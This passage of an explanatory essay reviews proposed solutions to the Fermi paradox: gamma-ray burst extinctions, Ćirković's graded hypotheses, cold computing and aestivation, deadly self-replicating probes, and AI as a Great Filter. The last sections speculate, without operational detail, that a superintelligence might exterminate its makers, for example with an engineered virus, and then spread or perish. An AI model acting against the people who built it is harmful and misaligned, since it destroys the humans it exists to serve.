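Later estimates suggest that bursts threaten individual planets but do not reset the whole Galaxy. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, put the chance that a burst caused a mass extinction on Earth in the last 500 million years at 50%. The danger depends strongly on location. They estimated a 95% probability of a lethal burst within 13,000 light years of the Galactic centre, and less than 50% beyond 33,000. (Earth is about 26,000 light years out.)

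Li and Zhang (2015), in *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?*, calculated 0.93 lethal long bursts per 500 million years at Earth's distance from the Galactic centre, and 2.91 at the radius that encloses half the Galaxy's mass. At those rates, a planet has a 69% chance of avoiding a lethal burst for 200 million years at Earth's distance, and still a 31% chance at the half-mass radius. Planets in different regions would also be hit at different times, so the bursts would not synchronise their biospheres.

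The true rate may be much lower. Long bursts seem to come mainly from metal-poor stars, and the Milky Way has become rich in metals. Gowanlock (2016), in *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy*, therefore expected them to be rare here. *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018) reports that if only very metal-poor stars produce them, Gowanlock's model implies that bursts sterilized very few of the Galaxy's stars in the last billion years. It adds that the origin of bursts remains poorly understood.

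An exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst in October 2022 provided evidence to the contrary. If it belonged to a population of bursts with narrow jets, every part of the Galaxy suffers an extinction-level burst about once in 500 million years, according to *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024). But narrow jets would hit different planets at different times, so they too would fail to synchronize the development of life across the Galaxy.

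Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, asked how often bursts would have to strike to stop life from recovering between evolutionary milestones. They concluded that bursts could hold back advanced life only much closer to the Galactic centre than we are.

The past was probably more dangerous, as Annis supposed. Piran and Jimenez concluded that life like Earth's could not have existed anywhere more than about 5 billion years ago. That would shorten the head start of the oldest planets, but 5 billion years is still 50 times the longest Fermi-Hart estimate. Conditions may also no longer be improving. In the galaxy simulations of *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026), extinctions in the late universe make planets uninhabitable faster than new habitable ones form.

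### A special time instead of a special place

Ćirković called gradualism the easiest assumption to give up because geology, evolutionary biology and astronomy had already undermined it. Those fields show that catastrophes happen, but the phase transition depends on the much stronger claim that catastrophes affected most of the Galaxy together and faded at about the right time.

He also admitted that we would then be living in "a rather special epoch in Galactic history". But his definition of Copernicanism includes our being typical in time. If the Galaxy takes 100 million years to fill with civilizations and is about 10 billion years old, we would be living in a window that covers 1% of its history. Taken at face value, this violates the assumption he wanted to save.

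One defence appeals to observation selection. Before the transition, catastrophes would have destroyed complex life before it produced anyone like us. After it, established civilizations would leave no room for newcomers, much as nobody expects to find an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe. Young civilizations would therefore always find themselves in the transition, and we would be typical of them.

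This is a fair reply, but Rare Earth supporters can likewise say that observers always find themselves on exceptional planets and that we are typical observers. Ćirković acknowledged in *Earths – Rare in Time, Not in Space* (2004) that the two views have important similarities in this respect. The phase transition still has one advantage, since it predicts many contemporaries we could look for.

In a later and more radical defence, *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argued that being typical in time has no clear meaning. We can define a typical place because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, so a large enough volume gives a stable average. Time has no such average. Stars will eventually stop forming, and if the future is endless, the long-run average rate of star formation is zero, which makes any era with new stars atypical, including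 ours. They compared judging the present typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score so far seems typical enough.

If Ćirković and Balbi are right, a special epoch doesn't violate Copernicanism, because there is no standard for what counts as a typical epoch. But they allow comparisons within a limited period, such as the era of star formation, provided we know how the relevant conditions change over that period. So the transition could still be an unusual moment in the Galaxy's history so far.

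They also remark that dropping the assumption of typicality in time can make many discussions of Fermi's paradox moot. The inference from old planets to old civilizations becomes doubtful, because it assumes that a planet was as likely to produce a civilization billions of years ago as it is now. The ages of existing planets are unaffected, since astronomers can estimate them without knowing the future.

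Gradualism asserts nearly the same thing as Copernicanism in time. Ćirković even illustrates both with the steady-state theory, which held that the universe looks the same at all times and which cosmologists abandoned for the Big Bang in the 1960s. In 2009 he cited the theory's defeat as a failure of gradualism, and in 2019 he and Balbi cited it as the loss of any basis for typicality in time. Giving up gradualism therefore seems a small concession partly because Ćirković counts it separately from Copernicanism in time, although rejecting one largely means rejecting the other.

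### The grades of 2018

In 2009, Ćirković listed a few ideas under "other solutions". One was persistence, in which colonization spreads unevenly and leaves large empty bubbles, one of which contains Earth. He objected that civilizations would all have to expand in a similar way, and that we should still detect those outside our bubble. Another was Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's proposal that rapid expansion is unsustainable, so civilizations stay compact or grow slowly.

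In Ćirković's book *The Great Silence*, these became the logistic family, which a *CERN Courier* review describes as appealing to universal physical, economic or metabolic limits. By then he had 36 named hypotheses, and he graded each from A to F.

| Family | Assumption given up | Hypotheses | Some grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Naive realism | 13 | New Cosmogony, B |
| Rare Earth | Copernicanism | 5 | Gaian Window, A− |
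| Neocatastrophic | Gradualism | 10 | Deadly Probes, B+; Astrobiological Phase Transition, B |
| Logistic | Usual economic expectations about advanced civilizations | 8 | Galactic Stomach Ache, C |

New Cosmogony is Lem's idea that the oldest civilizations have merged so fully with nature that we mistake their activity for the laws of physics. In Galactic Stomach Ache, a life without stress eventually ruins every civilization. Nine hypotheses received failing grades, and no hypothesis received a straight A, which would have meant declaring the paradox solved.

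The Gaian Window received the book's highest grade, its only A-minus. It builds on the "Gaian Bottleneck" that Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver proposed in 2016. Young rocky planets tend to overheat or freeze. Life can help stabilize the climate by changing the atmosphere, but it must do so quickly, and on most planets it dies out first. Centauri Dreams' *A New Filter for Life's Survival* (2016) presented the bottleneck as a filter that life on Earth has already passed. Lineweaver also contributed the planetary ages that sharpened the paradox.

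The *CERN Courier* reviewer reports that Ćirković rated hypotheses by how fully they would solve the paradox, which helps to explain the grade. If nearly all life goes extinct early, there are no old civilizations to send signals, build large structures or leave ruins. The hypothesis also satisfies non-exclusivity, because it doesn't require civilizations to hide and the same physical processes operate on every planet. A reader's summary of *The Great Silence* cites work by René Heller and John Armstrong for the objection that some planets may be even better suited to life than Earth and could pass through the window more easily.

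The grade departs from Ćirković's 2009 view that gradualism was the least damaging assumption to give up. The Gaian Window makes Earth exceptional among planets where life began, and so gives up Copernicanism. It also fits poorly in a book that, in Wright's account, treats Rare Earth solutions as having lost nearly all credibility.

His sympathies seem to have changed less than his grades. The five hypotheses he listed as personal favourites include the phase transition and two other neocatastrophic ideas, but not the Gaian Window. In the preface to *Velika tišina*, he still describes himself as an optimist about extraterrestrial intelligence and denies that Earth is special in its physical properties or its position in space and time. The Gaian Window conflicts with his claim about Earth's physical properties, and the phase transition conflicts with his claim about its position, at least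 in time.

Broderick, reviewing *The Great Silence*, calls Ćirković's grades "rather subjective". They combine standards that can conflict, such as how much a hypothesis explains, how plausible it is and which assumptions it gives up. A reader who cares most about keeping Copernicanism could reasonably rank the phase transition above the Gaian Window, while one who wants a mechanism that works on every planet could keep Ćirković's order.

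## Could machine intelligence explain the silence, and what would that mean for humanity?

The historian of science Steven J. Dick argued in 2003 that astronomers thinking about extraterrestrials should take cultural evolution as seriously as biological evolution. If other civilizations exist, he wrote, the outcome may be "a postbiological universe in which machines are the predominant intelligence". Postbiological beings are intelligent machines or uploaded minds (minds copied from brains into computers) that descend from biological beings.

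Ćirković quoted this passage in 2009 and applied it to Fermi's paradox. The usual argument treats the urge to spread into empty territory as universal because living things on Earth have it. Ćirković replied that such drives come from our biological past and lose their relevance once evolution is no longer biological. Old machine civilizations might therefore have no interest in colonizing the Galaxy.

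### Would machines expand?

Machines could have good reasons to expand even without an instinct for it. The economist Robin Hanson gave two in *The Great Filter* (1998). Even a society absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and it would want to spread out so that no local disaster could destroy it. Ćirković later accepted much of this. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, whether a civilization wants knowledge, happiness or anything else that takes computing.

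In *Scientific American* in 2024, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio revived the suggestion that posthuman evolution would not involve natural selection and need not be expansionist. The earth scientist Craig Walton disagrees in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He points out that natural selection needs only copying, variation and some difference in success, so it would act on machines that copy themselves. A machine civilization might try to keep every copy identical, but a correction would take 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, and copies would have to adapt to local materials in the meantime. He thinks machines can be sure to avoid evolving only if they never expand.

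A civilization could still choose to stay compact, but that would explain the silence only if nearly all civilizations did the same. Ćirković had proposed a physical reason why they might.

### Computing in the cold

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that advanced civilizations want to process information as efficiently as possible. Erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) and releasing the heat into surroundings at temperature T costs at least

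E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is measured in kelvins above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, roughly 300 K, the cost is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The coldest natural surroundings available on a large scale are at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang. At that temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a joule can erase 111 times as many bits as at 300 K. Refrigerating a computer in a warm place doesn't save as much energy, because refrigeration also uses energy.

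The starlight that warms objects in the Galaxy weakens towards the edge. In the outermost regions, a large object's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the centre, and the computing it can do per joule rises as the temperature falls, in the same proportion. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also less of a threat there, and stars have used up less of the hydrogen, but matter eventually becomes too scarce to make going farther out worthwhile. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilizations to migrate to a ring near the Galaxy's rim. They compare these civilizations to city-states rather than empires, because they would be compact and waste little energy. Most searches have looked elsewhere.

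The advantage of the rim itself looks modest, however. At the energy densities Ćirković and Bradbury give for starlight and background radiation in our part of the Galaxy, a large object that absorbed all of this radiation would settle at about 3.5 K. It could then erase about 86 times as many bits per joule as at room temperature, and moving to empty intergalactic space would increase that number by only about 28%. A civilization could thus get most of the benefit by moving its computers well away from its own star.

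The model also assumes that civilizations share the goal of maximizing computing efficiency, which Ćirković and Bradbury call their most controversial assumption. A few civilizations that preferred to build around stars could still be conspicuous. In 2009 Ćirković conceded that the solution "modestly violates" non-exclusivity, the preference for explanations that need few independent causes.

### Waiting for a colder universe

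A civilization could also reach colder surroundings by waiting. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit would then take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today. Converting Earth's mass into energy at that point would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe now.

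The aestivation hypothesis is named after animals that sleep through hot summers. It proposes that an early civilization expands quickly, secures enough matter and then goes dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. The practical gain in computation per joule would be smaller than 10³⁰, because below about 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects, rather than heat, become the main source of errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when each joule will support about 270 million times as much computation as it does today.

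One testable consequence of the hypothesis is that a sleeping civilization should keep its resources from going to waste. Starlight is a minor loss, since a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. Black holes are a bigger problem because they permanently lock up ordinary matter. A civilization could reduce their number by adding dust to gas clouds so that the clouds break up into smaller stars. Astronomers would then see fewer massive stars than expected.

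Sandberg and colleagues admit that "it only takes one unusual civilization" to break an explanation of this kind. They answer that a dominant civilization could enforce restraint on the others in its territory. This would satisfy non-exclusivity, since one civilization's decision could keep a huge region quiet. But the enforcement would have to be invisible and allow humanity to develop at least this far.

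Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claim that a civilization could compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. The formula kT ln 2 gives the minimum energy needed to move one bit of disorder from a computer's memory into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the disorder must eventually go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that can still absorb disorder, such as bodies still at different temperatures. An engine running between two such bodies can clear a computer's memory and leave the disorder in them. Each bit erased uses up one bit of their remaining capacity, whether the civilization erases it now or a trillion years from now.

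A civilization would benefit from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and exhausted these differences. Until then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the cooling of the universe is another reason to expand. Even otherwise useless matter could serve as containers for background radiation, and each container would provide another place to put disorder.

The rebuttal also seems to undermine the case for the Galactic rim, since the efficiency gain there also comes from releasing heat into colder surroundings. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out parts of real cosmology that could invalidate both sides' conclusions. Machines may still prefer to sleep or stay in the cold for other reasons, but nobody has shown that the physics of computing gives all of them a strong motive to do so.

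### Transcendence and deadly probes

In 1933, Tsiolkovsky explained the silence by suggesting that older civilizations had evolved into a kind of "superreason" with interests we cannot imagine. Modern versions of this transcendence hypothesis often involve a technological singularity, in which progress becomes so fast that its results are beyond human understanding. Ćirković classed the idea as neocatastrophic because the change is sudden. He could not say how well it satisfies non-exclusivity, because nobody knows whether separate civilizations would change in similar ways.

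The radio astronomer Michael Garrett put numbers on a version of the idea in *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025). In his model, we can detect a civilization only after its technology becomes powerful enough and before it changes into something we don't recognize. He assumes that the technology improves a millionfold in between, which takes about 20 doublings, so

time detectable ≈ 20 × doubling time.

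A civilization whose technology doubles in capability every 25 years is detectable for about 500 years. If superintelligent machines shorten the doubling time to one year, it is detectable for only 20 years. If one new civilization appears in the Galaxy each century, as Garrett optimistically assumes, we could expect to detect five at any given time in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Civilizations could then be common and long-lived but still escape notice.

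This explanation works better for radio signals than for waste heat, which Garrett himself recommends searching for because it may persist. It also assumes that technology keeps improving. A civilization whose technology stalled while it was still detectable could remain visible for as long as it survived, so even a small fraction of such civilizations could undermine the explanation.

The deadly probes hypothesis does much better on non-exclusivity, because a single launch could silence the whole Galaxy. It proposes that one early civilization released self-replicating machines that destroy other civilizations, either by design or because a copying error turned harmless explorers into weapons. The machines might home in on radio signals from young civilizations. David Brin concluded in 1983 that this was one of only two hypotheses that fit both the observations and non-exclusivity.

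Hanson asked why killer probes wouldn't also colonize the systems they visited, since that would give them more resources and more copies, and deny both to their rivals. Probes that colonized would be visible, so they couldn't explain the silence. Probes that only killed would need a safeguard against evolving into colonists, even though one version of the hypothesis starts with a copying error. Our survival is only weak evidence against them, because Earth's radio signals have been travelling for little more than a century and have reached a tiny part of the Galaxy.

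### AI as a Great Filter

Civilizations might also destroy themselves. In 2009 Ćirković added the misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to the older fear of nuclear war, and raised the same non-exclusivity objection to all of them.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) suggests why separate civilizations might all meet the same end. The "Great Filter" is Hanson's name for whatever prevents dead matter from giving rise to a civilization that expands visibly across space. Garrett suggests that AI develops faster than space settlement everywhere, because software can improve rapidly while limits on energy and materials slow progress in spaceflight. Every civilization would then face superintelligence while still confined to one planet. AI weapons might escalate a war that destroys it, or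 a superintelligence might eliminate it, for example with an engineered virus.

He estimates that civilizations last 100 to 200 years after they begin communicating by radio. If one new civilization arises per century, the Galaxy would contain only one or two at any time, which is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

At the same rate, however, the filter would have to stop almost every civilization. One civilization per century adds up to 50 million over 5 billion years, so we should expect at least one to have survived and spread unless each had less than about a one in 50 million chance of doing so. Civilizations that develop technologies in the same order would probably face similar dangers, but that doesn't mean almost all of them would fail. If civilizations are much rarer than Garrett's optimistic figure, the filter could be weaker, but there would also be less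 silence for it to explain.

Another difficulty is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett notes that postbiological civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. He takes their absence as further evidence for a filter and concludes that both the makers and their machines may perish. A nuclear war could destroy both, but it is harder to see why a superintelligence that released a virus to kill its makers would then die too.

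Walton calls it contrived to suppose that an AI aggressive enough to exterminate its creators would then never expand. He concludes that either the AI must also destroy itself or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to reach this stage. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that once a civilization has self-replicating probes, its later extinction cannot explain the silence, because the probes could carry on without it. Such probes would need AI, so a filter caused by AI would have to take effect before AI could run them.

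Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that civilizations die out as their populations decline, and that their machines don't outlast them. In this proposal, machines never become conscious and remain tools, so they stop operating when nobody is left to use them. But a machine doesn't need consciousness to keep copying itself, any more than a bacterium does. The proposal also requires population decline to end in extinction almost everywhere.

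Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, draws the opposite conclusion from advances in AI. Once machines can mine, build and repair in space without help, expansion takes few resources. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in Earth's orbit could supply in less than a day. One probe launched each year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Rational machines would do this to gather knowledge and to preserve themselves and biological life, so Ivliev infers that no old civilization within reach of us developed such machines.

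That inference assumes that we would have noticed the probes. Ivliev expects them to be small and quiet, and searchers have examined very little of the Solar System closely enough to find such objects. In 2009 Ćirković called the belief that there is no trace of visitors here "still an act of faith". Quiet machines may therefore fit the evidence better than an AI that kills its makers and vanishes. But they would explain the whole silence only if every expanding civilization remained quiet.

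### A forecast for humanity

Ćirković argued in 2009 that any solution to Fermi's paradox also has implications for our future. If Earth is typical, older inhabited planets show on average what will happen here. If their civilizations destroyed themselves, we probably will too, and if they fell into permanent totalitarianism, we have little chance of avoiding it. He called this correspondence "mirroring".

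Hanson had made a similar argument in 1998. He listed the steps from a suitable star system, through the origin of life and intelligence, to expansion across space. Since we see no such expansion, at least one step must be much harder than it looks. The chance that a planet passes through all of them is

chance of reaching our stage × chance of expanding visibly from there.

Suppose the Galaxy has a billion suitable planets and none has produced a visible expansion. The chance that a given planet reaches our stage, multiplied by the chance of going on from there to expand visibly, is then probably no more than about one in a billion. The more likely planets are to reach our stage, the lower the limit on our chance of going on. If one planet in ten reaches it, that chance is at most about one in 100 million, but if only one in a billion does, the silence is no evidence about our prospects.

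This is why Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), hoped that the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. As The Wilson Quarterly (2008) summarized his reasoning about Mars, if life arose twice in one small planetary system, it has probably arisen in many galaxies, so its origin cannot be the hard step and the filter is more likely to lie ahead. This holds only if Martian life arose independently of life on Earth. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021), Hanson extended the point to anything short of a huge civilization, visible on astronomical scales. Finding a modest civilization like ours would suggest that our stage is easy to reach, while finding a huge one would prove that others can get past it.

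Hanson and Bostrom therefore hope that Earth is rare. In Ćirković's terms, they would rather give up Copernicanism than expect a catastrophe. He thinks the phase transition hypothesis avoids this choice. The catastrophes it proposes had external causes and are becoming less frequent, so they give us no reason to expect that we will fail. The hypothesis also implies that there are no much older civilizations whose fate we should expect to share. But the evidence for catastrophes on that scale is weak.

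The forecast is also weaker than it seems, because the silence is evidence only about civilizations we could see. A civilization can survive without being visible from another star. If older civilizations live quietly on modest amounts of energy, mirroring predicts that we will too. Hanson counts this as a failure to fulfil our potential, even though humanity would survive.

We can learn from the fate of older civilizations only if they existed. We should expect a silent Galaxy whether many civilizations reached our stage and stopped or none did. To decide between these possibilities, we need a rule for interpreting our own existence. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict. Suppose that under one hypothesis a million civilizations in the Galaxy reach our stage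 and then fail, while under another only one ever gets this far. If we start with even odds, SIA favours the first by a million to one. A rule based only on whether at least one such civilization would exist leaves the odds even. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right, so we cannot derive a probability of disaster from the silence alone.

Hanson thought a warning could still be useful, because it would justify greater care about dangers such as nuclear war and ecological collapse. But if many civilizations failed at our stage, some of them presumably noticed the silence and took precautions too. A filter that stopped them all would have to be something that ordinary precautions don't prevent.

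The silence is a particularly poor guide to the danger from AI. An AI that destroyed its makers and spread across the Galaxy should be visible, so we can infer that this has rarely or never happened nearby. That could be because such an AI is unlikely, or because no civilization near us has built one. In the second case, as Walton points out, humanity could be the first victim of an expanding AI or survive alongside it.
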